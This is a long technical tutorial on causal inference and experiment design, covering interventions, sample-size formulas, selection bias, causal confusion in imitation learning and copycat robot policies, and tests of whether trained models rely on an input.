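Setting Z shows only whether Z is a cause of Y. If Y does not respond, Z may be an effect of Y, share a cause with it, or correlate with it only because of selection. To find out whether Z is an effect of Y, we have to set Y and see whether Z changes. For example, heating the room raises the thermometer's reading, so the reading is an effect of the room's temperature.

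If neither variable responds to the other, it helps to look at cases left out of the data. Including them removes a correlation that comes only from selection, but not one that comes from a common cause. The mechanic, for example, would also check cars that start.

Real inputs can combine these structures. If each variable responds to the other, they form a loop. If Z causes Y and they also share a hidden cause, the answers match the first row of the table, but the size of the effect does not match the correlation. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, detect such hidden causes with a "do-see" test, which compares outcomes when we set a variable to a value with outcomes when it takes that value by itself. When we see the thermometer read 3, the room temperature averages 2.67, but when we set the reading to 3, it averages 0. If it averaged 1 after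 we set the reading, the thermometer would have some effect on the room, but too little to explain the whole correlation.

### How many cases the test needs

If we read the fitted model 0.2X + 0.8Z as a causal claim, it predicts that raising the thermometer by 3 warms the room by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The number of days we need to check this depends on how much the room temperature varies anyway. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

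cases per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the target within each group and δ is the difference we want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists, which statisticians call the power of the test. (Liu and colleagues use the same formula with 15.7 rounded up to 16.)

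The room temperature has a variance of 2, so detecting a difference of 2.4 takes 15.7 × 2 / 2.4² ≈ 5.45 days per group, which rounds up to six. This formula assumes we know the variance. If we have to estimate it from the same few days, we need seven. Detecting an effect a tenth as large, 0.24, takes a hundred times as many days, or about 545 per group.

We can reduce the number of days by recording the weather and adjusting for it in the analysis. This halves σ² to 1, so the test needs about 273 days per group.

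A small experiment can find no difference even when one exists. With six days per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.6 on either side of the observed difference. A result near zero would therefore rule out an effect of 2.4, but not an effect of 1. With 545 days per group, the interval extends only 0.17 on either side.

The experiment on the target is much easier here. Once a heater fixes the room temperature, the thermometer readings have a variance of only 0.25, so 44 days per group would be enough to detect the effect on them of raising the room temperature by as little as 0.3.

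### Choosing what to set

An intervention is informative only if the rival causal explanations predict different results for it. If they predict the same results, collecting more cases won't settle the question. The table shows the averages predicted by the true graph of the three-variable example and by the rival graph from the previous section, which fits the passive data equally well.

| Intervention | True graph: X → Y → Z | Rival: X → Z, with X and Z → Y |
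|---|---|---|
| do(X = 3) | Y = 3, Z = 3 | Y = 3, Z = 3 |
| do(Y = 3) | X = 0, Z = 3 | X = 0, Z = 0 |
| do(Z = 3) | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 2.4 |

Setting the room temperature or the thermometer reading would distinguish the two graphs, and setting the room temperature gives the wider gap between their predictions. Changing the weather wouldn't help, because both graphs predict the same result.

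*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. The experimenter lists the causal models that fit the data so far, carries out the intervention on which their predictions differ most, discards the models that predicted the wrong result, and repeats. Eslami tested the procedure on a simulated chain of four variables in which each of the three arrows could point either way, giving eight possible graphs. Choosing interventions this way identified the right graph after 1.5 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 when choosing at random. The best choice was always one of the two middle variables, because setting one of them reveals the direction of the arrows on both sides of it.

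The intervention is also a better test on days when the thermometer would otherwise show a value far from the one we set. Suppose we set it to 3 on some days and leave it alone on others. Under the rival graph, setting it to 3 changes the room temperature by 0.8 × (3 − x), where x is that day's weather. The change is 3.2 on a cold day with x = −1, but zero on a day with x = 3, because the thermometer would have shown about 3 anyway. Under the true graph, the room temperature doesn't change on either day, so the two graphs' predictions differ only on the cold day.

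More extreme settings also make the predictions differ more, but they can cost more or push a system into a state in which it behaves differently. Eslami therefore subtracts a cost from the predicted disagreement. Suppose two variables have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If one is set to a value *a*, the two causal directions give predictions for the other's average that differ by 0.6*a*. If the cost is 0.2*a*², the best setting is 1.5, even if settings up to 3 are possible.

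A large gap between predictions is less useful if the outcome is very noisy. In *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions*, Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2021) score each possible target by how much the average outcome varies between candidate graphs, divided by how much outcomes vary within each graph. On simulated random graphs of 15 variables, their method recovered every arrow, while random targeting made between 1.4 and 7.2 errors on average, depending on how densely the variables were connected. On real measurements of proteins in cells, both methods ended with six errors, though targeting by score needed less data. Researchers disagree about whether the reference graph for those proteins is correct.

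Scherrer and colleagues' method rarely intervenes on variables that affect nothing else, such as a thermometer's reading, because setting them reveals little about the rest of the graph. Someone who only wants to know whether the thermometer heats the room should still set its reading. The best intervention therefore depends on whether the goal is to learn the whole graph or to check one input.

AI agents often choose their experiments badly. Liu and colleagues gave 13 language models a limited budget to find the direct causes of an outcome in simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names. In 94.5% of the errors, the agent had drawn its conclusion before collecting enough evidence. With 125 times the budget, one agent's success rate rose from 17% to 78%, but the agent still almost never held the other variables fixed. When given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled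 experiments and succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and succeeded in every system.

### How many experiments a whole graph needs

Checking one input takes one or two experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments it takes, in the worst case, to find every arrow among N variables. They assume no hidden common causes, no selection, no loops, and enough data in each experiment to show exactly which variables are independent.

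If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when there are more than two variables. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. There is also a formula for cases in between, where an experiment can randomise at most k variables and k is less than half of N:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k).

| Variables | One at a time | Up to four at once | Any number at once |
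|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 31 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 511 | 11 |

Randomising many variables together requires far fewer experiments because each experiment can test many pairs. To find the direction between two variables, we need an experiment that randomises exactly one of them. If we randomise both, we learn nothing about that pair, because this cuts any arrow between them. Suppose we number eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises only one member of each pair. A fourth round, in which we only observe, shows which pairs have a direct link at all.

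For two variables, the formula gives two experiments, one of which is passive observation. This is less than the table of outcomes requires because Eberhardt and colleagues assume there are no common causes or selection. Under their assumptions, if Z correlates with Y but setting Z leaves Y unchanged, Y must cause Z. Without those assumptions, we also have to set Y.

Hidden common causes and loops make the direction harder to settle. Xu and Zhang report an earlier result that, when there are loops but no hidden common causes, finding every arrow can take at least five experiments if the largest group of variables that all affect each other has five members. One of those experiments must set four variables at once. Xu and Zhang prove that hidden common causes can raise both the number of experiments and the number of variables that must be set at once. Their own method finds all the arrows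 and most of the hidden common causes, but it doesn't find a hidden cause shared by two variables that directly affect each other.

Worst-case numbers can be too pessimistic for typical graphs. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers interventions on randomly chosen single variables. It allows hidden common causes but assumes that each intervention noticeably changes every variable downstream. In random graphs where a constant share of all variable pairs are joined by an arrow, the expected share of arrows whose direction remains unknown shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In sparse graphs this share need not shrink, but it becomes more predictable as the graph grows.

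### Interventions that change more than one thing

If we warm the thermometer with a hair dryer, we may also warm the room. We could then wrongly conclude that the thermometer's reading affects the room temperature, when the hair dryer affects both. One remedy is a sham intervention, in which we run the hair dryer for just as long on the days when we don't warm the thermometer, but point it elsewhere. Another is to repeat the test with a different method, such as pressing a thumb on the bulb, because two methods are unlikely to have the same side effect.

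An intervention can also create an effect that does not normally occur. *A Critique on the Interventional Detection of Causal Relationships* (Saremi, 2020) describes a hypothetical gene that becomes active only when two proteins are abundant together, which never happens naturally. An experiment that raises both protein levels activates the gene, which then affects other parts of the cell. The effect is real, but it cannot explain a correlation in data from undisturbed cells. Keeping each variable within its normal range is not enough to prevent this, because the combination may still be abnormal.

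Sometimes we know that an event changed a system, but not which variable it changed directly. For example, after a software update to a building's climate system, room temperatures and thermometer readings might both rise. The update may have changed the heating, the thermometers or both. To find out, we can measure room temperature independently and compare the thermometer readings at each temperature before and after the update. The average reading at a given temperature stays the same if the update changed only the heating, but shifts if it also changed the thermometers. *DODO* (2025) mentions a framework called Joint Causal Inference, which combines data from several such situations even if researchers do not know exactly what changed in each.

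### Selection before and after the intervention

Most experiments use people or things that have already been selected in some way. Drug trials enrol patients, and companies test new features on existing users. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) shows that, in such experiments, intervening on only one of two variables can fail to distinguish causation from selection.

In the paper's example, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, but both affect who gets Alzheimer's disease. A trial that enrols only Alzheimer's patients therefore finds a correlation between them. The doctors lower glucose in randomly chosen patients, and their hearing does not change. But the relationship between the two changes, because the treated patients now have lower glucose with the same hearing. We would see the same pattern if hearing affected glucose, so standard methods would wrongly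 conclude that it does. Both explanations imply the same independences within each group and the same changes between the groups, so a larger trial would not help a method that relies on these.

Changing the patients' hearing as well would settle the question. Their glucose would then change if hearing affected it, but not if the association came from selection alone. The right-hand column of the table of outcomes shows this difference.

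Selection also makes it harder to work out what an intervention changed. If the relationship between two variables stays stable without selection, that is evidence that the intervention acted on the cause and changed the effect only through it. This check is unreliable under selection, because the relationship can change even if the intervention did not act on the effect directly.

An experiment can also go wrong when selection happens after the intervention. Suppose a carmaker charges or drains the batteries of random cars on the road, then looks only at those that arrive in the workshop because they will not start. As in the mechanic's records, every car there with a charged battery has a broken starter, but few cars with a drained battery do, so draining the battery seems to repair the starter. To avoid this, the carmaker has to compare all the cars in each group, including those that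 never reach the workshop. The same problem arises in medical trials when patients drop out because of the treatment.

### When nobody can set the variable

The most informative experiment may be harmful or impossible. Eslami's procedure therefore starts with a list of acceptable interventions and searches only among those.

Researchers cannot give people pneumonia to see whether they cough, but they can treat people who already have it. A trial can randomly assign patients to two accepted treatments. If pneumonia causes the coughing and one treatment clears the infection faster, coughing should also stop sooner in that group. This test works only if the faster treatment does not suppress coughing directly, since a treatment that did could reduce coughing even if pneumonia had not caused it.

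When researchers cannot set an input directly, they may be able to randomise something that influences it. For example, they cannot force people to exercise, but they can offer a free exercise class to randomly chosen people. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they attended, because people who attend may differ from those who stay away. The offer must affect the outcome only through exercise. Genetic studies use the random inheritance of gene variants in the same way. These studies can need many more people than ones that set the input directly. If only one person in ten takes up the offer, the average effect is a tenth as large, and the study needs about a hundred times as many people.

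Other people's decisions can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Suppose a hospital replaces one make of X-ray machine with another for all its patients. If the share of patients with a collapsed lung stays the same, the make of machine probably does not cause the disease, even if the two were correlated before. Something else, such as the season, may have changed at the same time, so it helps to compare the hospital with another that kept its old machines.

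Statistical adjustment, a weaker alternative, estimates an effect from passive data by comparing cases that have the same values of other variables. Liu and colleagues point out that it can replace an experiment if the data include the variables needed to remove every misleading correlation. But adjusting for common causes does not correct the mistake of treating an effect as a cause. If we compare days with the same weather, a thermometer reading that is 1 higher still goes with a room that is 0.8 warmer. Someone who assumed that the thermometer could only be a cause would conclude that it warms the room by 0.8, when its actual effect is zero.

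## Imitation learning: mistaking the results of an expert's actions for their reasons

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. When the model then acts on its predictions, its actions change the inputs it receives next. This doesn't happen with a model that only estimates the temperature of a room, because its estimates don't change the room.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method of imitation learning, trains a model to predict what the expert did at each moment from what the expert could observe. The trained model, or policy, then acts in the expert's place. The recorded observations contain the expert's reasons for acting, but also traces of what the expert has just done, and these traces often predict the next action very well.

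### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake only when the lamp is on.

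The lamp looks like a backward input, since braking switches it on. But the target is the driver's action now, and the lamp in the current picture shows what the driver did a moment ago. Once we date the variables, the lamp is a confounded input. If t is the present moment, two causal chains start from a pedestrian in the road:

pedestrian at t − 1 → braking at t − 1 → lamp at t

pedestrian at t − 1 → pedestrian at t → braking at t

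De Haan and colleagues draw a more general graph, in which the previous state of the world and the previous action together influence everything in the current picture. Earlier braking also slows the car, for example, which affects whether the driver still needs to brake. Switching the lamp on by hand would immediately show that it doesn't cause the driver to brake, because the driver would carry on as before.

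### Why the fault appears only when the model drives

Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames at ten frames per second. The driver brakes for pedestrians 50 times, for three seconds each time, so the brake is on in 1,500 frames. The lamp differs from the driver's current action only in the 100 frames where the driver has just pressed or released the brake. A model that copies the lamp is therefore right in 99% of frames, and it does equally well on held-out recordings.

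Suppose the network can also detect pedestrians, but is correct about whether one is present in only 95% of frames, with independent errors. A model that used only this information would be right 95% of the time. When the lamp is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the driver is braking only 10% of the time, because false alarms greatly outnumber the 50 moments at which braking starts. When the lamp is on and the network detects nobody, the driver is still braking 60% of the time. The most accurate predictor of the driver's action therefore follows the lamp in every case, and adding pedestrian detection doesn't improve it.

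When the model drives, its own braking controls the lamp. The car starts with the brake released, so the lamp is off. Because the lamp is off, the model does not brake, and the lamp stays off. The model misses all 50 stops. The model that used only pedestrian detection had a worse held-out score, but it would brake in 95% of the frames where it should and in 5% of the others.

The lamp still shows whether the car was braking a moment ago, but the rule that decides when to brake changes when the model drives. The driver's previous action carried information about pedestrians because the driver had seen them. That information is missing from the model's previous action, which the model chose based on the lamp. Held-out recordings cannot reveal this, since the driver set the lamp in every frame.

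### Evidence from games and driving

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: MountainCar (driving a car out of a valley), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert for each task by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and recorded its behavior. They then trained pairs of identical networks on the same recordings. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen.

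All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that could see the previous action either needed many more recordings to earn the same reward as those that couldn't, or never earned it. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that didn't, but still earned less reward.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with human players and 15 Atari games. Ordinary behavioural cloning scored lower in all 15 when it was shown the previous action. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task, from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack.

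In these experiments, the researchers added the misleading input on purpose. De Haan and colleagues cite a more natural case, in which Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the realistic game Grand Theft Auto V. One version of the network also received the car's recent path, which reveals the driver's recent actions.

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
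| Distance driven | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The network with history predicted the driver better but drove much worse. The table alone does not prove that the network was copying past actions, because a path contains other information that could mislead it.

### A search over masks

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to find out which inputs the expert was responding to and hide the rest. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Hopper's 14 inputs already give 16,384, and training a separate network for each would take too long, so the researchers trained one network to handle them all. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for each input that the network may use. The policy for a given mask is

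π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where f is the network and ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The network also receives the mask itself, so that it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. Training draws a new mask at random for each example and minimises the average loss

E_G[loss(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A)],

where A is the expert's action. Afterwards, choosing a mask gives a policy that uses only those inputs, with no further training.

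Held-out recordings can't show which mask is right, because a mask that keeps the lamp scores best on them. The search therefore needs new evidence from outside the recordings. It gives each input a weight w and draws masks with probability

p(G) ∝ exp(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ).

All weights start at zero, which makes every mask equally likely. Raising an input's weight makes masks that keep it more common.

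One version of the search, which the researchers call policy execution, uses rewards:

1. Draw a mask and let its policy act for one episode, such as one game.
2. Record the total reward for the episode.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, using all the episodes so far. Its coefficients are the new weights.
4. Repeat, and finally choose the most probable mask.

If keeping the lamp tends to lower the reward, its weight becomes negative and the search drops it. The regression estimates one number per input instead of one per mask, so the search doesn't have to try every combination of inputs.

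The other version asks the expert:

1. Run policies with random masks and collect the situations they reach.
2. Score each situation X by how much the policies disagree about it, D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))]. Here π_mix is the mixture of all the policies, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the situations with the highest scores.
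4. Draw masks, measure how well each policy matches the expert's answers, and adjust the weights by linear regression so that masks with smaller errors become more probable.

In the driving example, the policies would disagree when a pedestrian is in the road and the lamp is off. The recordings contain few such frames, but a model that follows the lamp soon produces more. The driver's answer in any of these frames is evidence against the policy that relies on the lamp.

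### What the search achieved

When it used rewards, the search identified the right inputs for MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and its policies earned nearly as much reward as policies trained without the previous action as an input. GAIL, a rival method that trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Including the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL's performance, presumably because GAIL learns from its own attempts as well as from recordings.

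Asking the expert also worked on these two tasks, but earned lower final rewards. It needed far fewer questions than DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the policy has reached and retrains on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to earn similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The Atari games were harder because their inputs are pixels, and no single pixel stands for the ball or for the displayed action. The researchers first trained another network to summarise each picture in 30 or 50 numbers. Using rewards to search for which numbers to keep helped in all three games. In Pong, the search kept the numbers that described the ball and paddles and dropped those that described the displayed action. Guiding the search by asking the expert was ineffective, which the researchers explain by saying that agreeing with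 the expert is an imperfect stand-in for earning rewards.

The search works best if each input represents a single thing. To test this, the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input combined all three. A mask over these mixed inputs cannot hide the previous action without also hiding part of what the policy needs. Mixing lowered the final reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 questions to the expert.

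De Haan and colleagues also explain why they could not identify the causes from the recordings alone. A standard test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes then added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the misleading input added 0.027. The simulator computes each state exactly from the previous state and action, so the current state adds no information once those are known. This violates the faithfulness assumption, and the test would wrongly indicate that none of the inputs is a cause.

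### Is the problem causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies go wrong in this way but reject the proposed explanation. They argue that the supposed confounder in the 2019 experiments is the previous state and action, both of which are in the recordings. Behavioural cloning would then learn the expert's true rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, and argue that feedback makes it worse.

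If a policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, it can make about T²ε errors over T steps in the worst case. This is because one error can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the policy errs again. Without this feedback, it would make about Tε errors. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the feedback can raise the expected number of errors from 0.1 to 10.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues trained clones of experts on standard tasks, using 25 recordings for each. The clones scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, against 3,554. The researchers also report reasonable results when they repeated the 2019 experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. The scores show that cloning can work well on these tasks, but they don't show that an input revealing the previous action is harmless.

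Their own remedy runs the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then gives recordings of those situations more weight in training. It does not try to identify causes. For example, the driving network might detect every pedestrian perfectly but rely on the lamp because the lamp is simpler. Suppose the driver's recordings contain 50 frames with a pedestrian in the road and the lamp off, but there are 1,500 such frames when the lamp-copying model drives. The remedy would give the 50 frames 30 times their usual weight and give no weight to frames with the lamp on, because this model never reaches them. The training error from copying the lamp would then rise from 1% to 15%. The retrained model will reach different situations, so the procedure has to be repeated.

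Reweighting does not help the network that detects pedestrians only 95% of the time. Frames that look the same to the network get the same weight, so the lamp remains the best predictor of what the driver did. The driver has seen a pedestrian that the network missed, which makes the pedestrian a hidden common cause. Spencer and colleagues concede that in such cases the 2019 diagnosis is right and policies can fail even with unlimited data. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the model can observe all the expert's reasons. Real cameras miss some of what drivers notice, so both kinds of failure probably occur on the road.

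### Remedies that need neither rewards nor questions

Asking an expert can be expensive, and running a bad driving policy on a real road to collect rewards is dangerous. Some older methods avoid both by limiting the network's access to past information during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one that hides a car's past positions in half of the training examples, so the network has to learn other cues. A similar method, which hid inputs at random during training but not during use, generally helped less than the search over masks in the 2019 experiments.

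Researchers can often choose how a recording starts. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this by placing the system in a random starting state and then letting the expert take over. They summarise each picture as a few separate features, and keep a feature only if some part of the starting state correlates both with that feature in the first picture and with the expert's actions soon afterwards. An indicator of the previous action fails this test because there is no previous action for it to show in the first picture.

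In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the method correctly hid a coloured square that revealed the previous action. The policy did almost as well as one for which the researchers covered the square by hand. On a task with a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, probably because the features were not cleanly separated.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead record where the expert looks. They collected 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving with an eye tracker. Their training adds a second term to the loss:

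loss = error in predicting the action + λ × squared difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map.

The activity map shows which parts of the picture the network responds to most strongly, and λ sets the weight given to the gaze. The trained policy can run without an eye tracker.

When the screen displayed the previous action, gaze training improved scores by 27.1% on average over ordinary cloning, compared with 13.0% on unaltered screens. But it recovered only part of the lost score. In DemonAttack, displaying the previous action cut ordinary cloning's score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised it to 437.

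The method assumes that people's gaze does not depend on the misleading input. This is plausible for a number in the corner of a game, but less so for a dashboard, which drivers do look at. The method also guides the network on where to look, but not on which moments matter. If a network receives several consecutive frames, it can infer the previous action from the movement of the same objects the expert was watching. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for this form of the fault, known as the copycat problem.

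### Do large robot policies still copy?

Many robot policies avoid the copycat problem by using only the current picture, but some tasks require memory. In an example from *ActMem-VLA* (2026), a robot has to put an apple on a scale and later move it to a basket. When the apple is just above the scale, the two stages look almost the same, but the robot should lower the apple in the first stage and move it away in the second. Developers are therefore adding history back to the policies' inputs. *MEM* (2026) describes a policy with up to 15 minutes of memory.

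*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) measures copying by training a small network to predict each action from the one before, then comparing its error on the expert's actions with its error on a policy's actions. If the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the policy is probably copying its own previous actions. Older policies, which output a single best action, showed this pattern. In newer diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's without a special training task.

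Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use the past too little, and train them to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones. This approach, nearly the reverse of hiding the past, roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Their measure of how much a policy uses the past is indirect, because a policy with jerky movements would also be hard to predict, however much it relied on its history.

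Whether history harms performance seems to depend on the policy's design and the amount of data. Jang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextVLA* that a diffusion policy did significantly worse at a simulated assembly task when it saw eight frames instead of one, but that two large policies built on networks already trained on images and text did not. They attribute the difference to this earlier training. But Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 diffusion policies from scratch and found that, with a suitable architecture, long histories did little harm once there was enough data. On a version of the same assembly task, the drop in performance was no longer statistically significant with the largest dataset. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion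 policies.

Predicting further ahead also seems to help. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to output either 10 or 50 future actions at a time, and tested how well their internal features tracked progress through a task. The tracking errors grew by a factor of 7.2 with 10 actions and 2.9 with 50 when the test moved from the expert's recordings to the policy's own attempts. The brake light example suggests why. Copying the lamp is right for 99% of the driver's current actions, but for only 70% of those three seconds later (if the stops are well spaced), which is worse than always guessing that the brake is off.

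Even so, a policy can learn to track the right information in expert recordings and then fail to track it when acting on its own. In one of Mark and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. They trained the policy to track this number explicitly. Its accuracy improved on new recordings of the expert, but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to the recordings, which contain too few of the hesitations and mistakes that are common in a policy's own attempts. Their remedy is to show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that its clumsy attempts look like the expert's.

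The most direct evidence of persistent copying comes from robots that follow written directions. *MOON* (2026) examined moments when a robot had just moved forward and had strayed from its route. An expert kept going forward in 1.9% of these cases, while four policies with access to their history did so in 48.1%. When the researchers cleared the history, the figure fell to 10.9%.

Much of the harm from keeping the history after a mistake seems to come from having a long history at all, so copying particular actions does not fully explain it. Keeping the history lowered the robots' success rate by 13.2 percentage points. Replacing it with a history from another scene still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and replacing it with noise of the same length lowered it by 7.7. The noise result is the stronger evidence, because a history from another scene might still show a robot moving forward.

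Some large policies barely use their history. *Present but Not Remembered* (2026) found that what they stored was mostly a near-copy of the current picture, and that it affected their actions only when the current picture was uninformative. But CronusVLA feeds its history into every action, and inserting the history of a different attempt pulled the robot's actions towards that attempt. Being large therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe from copying, so developers need to test each design by changing its history.

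### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A related fault affects models that predict a whole sequence and then generate parts of it themselves, as language models do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

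The model predicts the expert's results perfectly. When the expert reaches for box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. But when the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the sequence. In all its training data, a choice of box 1 was followed by a prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

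The location of the prize, θ, is a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome. Seeing the expert choose box a is evidence about θ, but making the choice oneself is not:

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Both sums run over the two possible locations. The only difference is that the first uses the probability of each location given the choice, and the second uses the probability before any choice.

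Such errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and the model chooses twice before either box opens. After it picks box 1 once, its estimate that the prize is there rises from 50% to 90%, which makes it likely to pick box 1 again. If it does, the estimate rises to 98.8%, although neither choice gave it any information about the boxes. The lamp-copying car reinforces its error in a similar way, since it treats its own failure to brake as a sign that a driver saw no reason to.

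The correct procedure is to treat past observations as evidence and past actions as interventions, and so to draw the next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

The model can then still learn from what it finds in the box. But computing this probability requires knowing the causal structure, including the hidden cause, and a model trained only on the recorded choices and outcomes cannot recover it. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its actions this way if its training includes counterfactual feedback, meaning corrections based on what an expert would have done in the model's place. DAgger gets this kind of feedback by querying the expert.

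The fault disappears if the model's inputs include what the expert knew. If a label on each box shows its contents, the model's choice adds no information about where the prize is, so the prediction is the same whether the model observes the choice or makes it. Detailed observations often contain such clues, which limits the damage in practice.

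## Testing whether a trained model relies on the input

Editing Z in the data that a model receives shows whether the model relies on Z, while setting Z in the world shows whether Z causes the target. These experiments are easy to confuse because both change an input and observe the result. Researchers ran the first kind when they cleared a robot's history to see whether it would stop repeating itself.

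In the three-variable example, the best predictor is 0.2X + 0.8Z, where Z is the thermometer reading. Typing in a reading that is 1 higher raises the output by 0.8. Warming the real thermometer by 1 also raises the output by 0.8, because the model receives the new reading, but the room temperature stays the same.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, make the same distinction. They prove that a model's output responds only to the direct causes of its target when the data are faithful to the causal graph and include every relevant variable, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and no input is an effect of the target.

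The thermometer breaks the last condition and also distorts the result for the weather. If the outdoor temperature rises by 1, the room warms by 1 on average. Editing the weather input by 1 changes a weather-only model's output by the same amount. If the model also uses the thermometer, the same edit changes its output by only 0.2, so a backward input can make a real cause look unimportant.

### Combining the two findings

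| | Setting Z changes the target | Setting Z does not change the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing Z changes the output** | The model uses a cause | The model uses a surrogate input |
| **Editing Z does not change the output** | The model ignores a cause | The model ignores an input that is not a cause |

A backward input can do harm only in the top right cell, where changing the input changes the model's estimate but not the target. If the model did not use the thermometer reading, warming the bulb with a thumb would not change its estimate. If warming the thermometer also heated the room, a higher estimate would be correct. Showing that there is a problem therefore takes both experiments. They still cannot distinguish a backward input from a confounded one, which requires changing the target and checking whether the input changes.

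The bottom left cell is often harmless for prediction. If a model uses only the thermometer, changing the weather input to a heatwave does not change its output. But during a real heatwave, the room and the thermometer both warm up, and the estimate rises with them. The model fails only if someone uses it to predict the effect of a change in the weather but keeps the old thermometer reading.

### Shuffling an input

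The most common test of reliance is to shuffle one input's values among the cases and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) defines an input's importance as the average loss after shuffling minus the average loss before.

For the model 0.2X + 0.8Z, this is the same as mixing up the thermometer records. Shuffling Z raises the mean squared error from 0.2 to 3.08, so its importance is 2.88. The importance of X is only 0.08. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the general formula is

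importance = 2 × (weight)² × (variance of the input).

The formula does not depend on the direction of causation. The thermometer's score is 36 times the weather's, although only the weather affects the room.

Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur, such as a heatwave with a freezing thermometer. Borgonovo and colleagues mention datasets in which shuffling produces retired children and people who left school before they were born. A linear model applies the same formula to these cases as to any others, but a more flexible model has learned nothing about them, so its outputs can be almost arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains how this can make an irrelevant input look important in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When two inputs are strongly correlated, the forest's output for an impossible combination often comes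 from training cases that are far from the original, unshuffled case in both inputs, so shuffling an irrelevant input can still change the output a lot.

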